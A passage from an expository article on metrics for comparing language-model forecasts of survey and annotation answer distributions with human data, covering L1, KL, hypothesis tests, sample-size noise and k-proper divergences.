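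A score can also be expressed as a sample size. In the four-answer example, the raw answers of about 210 respondents would average an L1 distance of 0.08 from the true shares, the same as A. C's L1 is equivalent to about 130 respondents and B's to about 33. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a related idea for language models. It estimates how many simulated answers a surveyor should use when drawing conclusions about real people, and for yes-or-no questions it interprets this number as the number of human respondents the model is worth. Sample sizes are easy to explain, but one still has to choose a measure. By the KL floor, A is worth about 59 respondents and B about 72, which reverses their order under L1.

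### Testing instead of measuring

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to reporting KL or Wasserstein distances. They argue that the choice of measure is arbitrary and that, without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a middling value is large. They instead test whether the human and model answers could have come from the same distribution.

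Their test pools the two sets of answers, reassigns them at random to "human" and "model" many times, and computes a statistic similar to chi-squared each time. If the real division gives a larger statistic than almost all the random ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. They applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which answered 498 contentious survey questions in the role of people from various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected the hypothesis on at least 75% of the questions at the 5% level. A second test, based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, also found widespread mismatches. That distance isn't k-proper, but Thorarinsdottir and colleagues say their reservations concern rankings and may not apply to tests. It also requires the answers to have an order, which makes it a strange choice here, because the researchers who used it criticize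 Wasserstein distance for requiring defined gaps between the answers.

Unlike a bare distance, a test accounts for sample size, but its result depends on that size as much as on the forecast. For a question with four answers and a fixed forecast, a standard test multiplies the KL from the observed shares by 2n, where n is the number of respondents, and rejects the forecast if the result exceeds 7.8. The average result is about 3 plus 2n times the true KL. With 50 respondents, it is about 5.6 for A and 5.1 for B, so the test would usually accept both. With 1,000 respondents, it is about 54 and 45, so the test would reject both. The test can show whether the data are good enough to detect a forecast's errors, but not which forecast is better, so ranking them still requires a distance measure.

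### Are the samples large enough?

The LeWiDi contest on annotator disagreement has this problem. In the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues had ratings of each text from 4 to 6 people for sarcasm and from 2 to 21 for irony. The paraphrase data and the data on whether one sentence follows from another had only four annotators each. Neither of the contest's measures, L1 and Wasserstein distance, is k-proper at these sizes. The organizers call both measures intuitive and robust, and the limitation they mention is that the worst possible Wasserstein score depends on the dataset.

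Part of every score in the contest is sampling noise that no system could remove. With five raters, a perfect forecast has an expected L1 of 0.24 on a text that 90% of people would call ironic and 0.375 on a text that divides people evenly. The best system's L1 on the irony data was 0.422, so its real error may have been much smaller.

One of the two teams that tied for first place on irony, with a score of 0.428, had trained its system directly on L1. A system trained this way on five-rater targets learns to predict the median observed share, so it raises a 90% forecast to 100%. The published results don't show how much of the system's success came from this. L1 will also tend to favour any system that happens to be overconfident in the same way, even if no one is trying to exploit the score.

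The contest's choice is defensible if the aim is to predict what the five people who labelled a text said. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the top three teams overall predicted how each annotator would label a text, then combined the predictions into shares. The median of the five people's observed share is a reasonable forecast of their answers, but not of how the public would divide.

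The usual reply is that large samples remove the problem. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a divergence is "asymptotically proper" if it is bounded and if the distance between the true distribution and the observed frequencies shrinks to zero as the sample grows. L1, JS and Hellinger all qualify. On a yes-or-no question, the median number of "yes" answers is always within 0.7 of the mean, so the best L1 report is less than one percentage point from the true share with 100 respondents, but can be 13 points away with five.

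*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, samples about 100 respondents per question for the models to imitate but estimates the human distribution from the full survey. This removes most of the noise from the target but not from the forecast. A perfect simulator that gave 100 answers to a question with five equally common options would still have an expected L1 distance of 0.16.

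The reply is weaker for rare answers. If an answer's true share is 1%, most samples of 50 respondents contain nobody who gives it, so its median observed share is zero. In the four-answer example, a forecaster who knows the target could therefore lower their expected L1 distance by moving the fourth answer's 1% to the first answer, which is close to what C did. The improvement is only about 0.001, but under KL the same omission would risk an infinite score.

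Large samples are also unavailable for many of the questions people most want to ask. Only about thirty Black Republicans answer a typical wave of the Pew panel, and few annotation projects can pay for 100 labels per item. Kohli notes that most benchmarks collect three to five. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell whether a sample is large enough, and recommend k-proper divergences for ranking models at any sample size.

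Researchers who want to keep L1 because it is easy to read can also report a k-proper measure. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) does this for annotator disagreement, with a "soft" Brier score that averages the squared differences between the forecast and the share of annotators who chose each label. This score needs no smoothing, and sampling noise adds the same amount to every forecast's score in expectation. So if it and L1 disagree about which system is better on targets with five raters, overconfidence is one of the first things to check.
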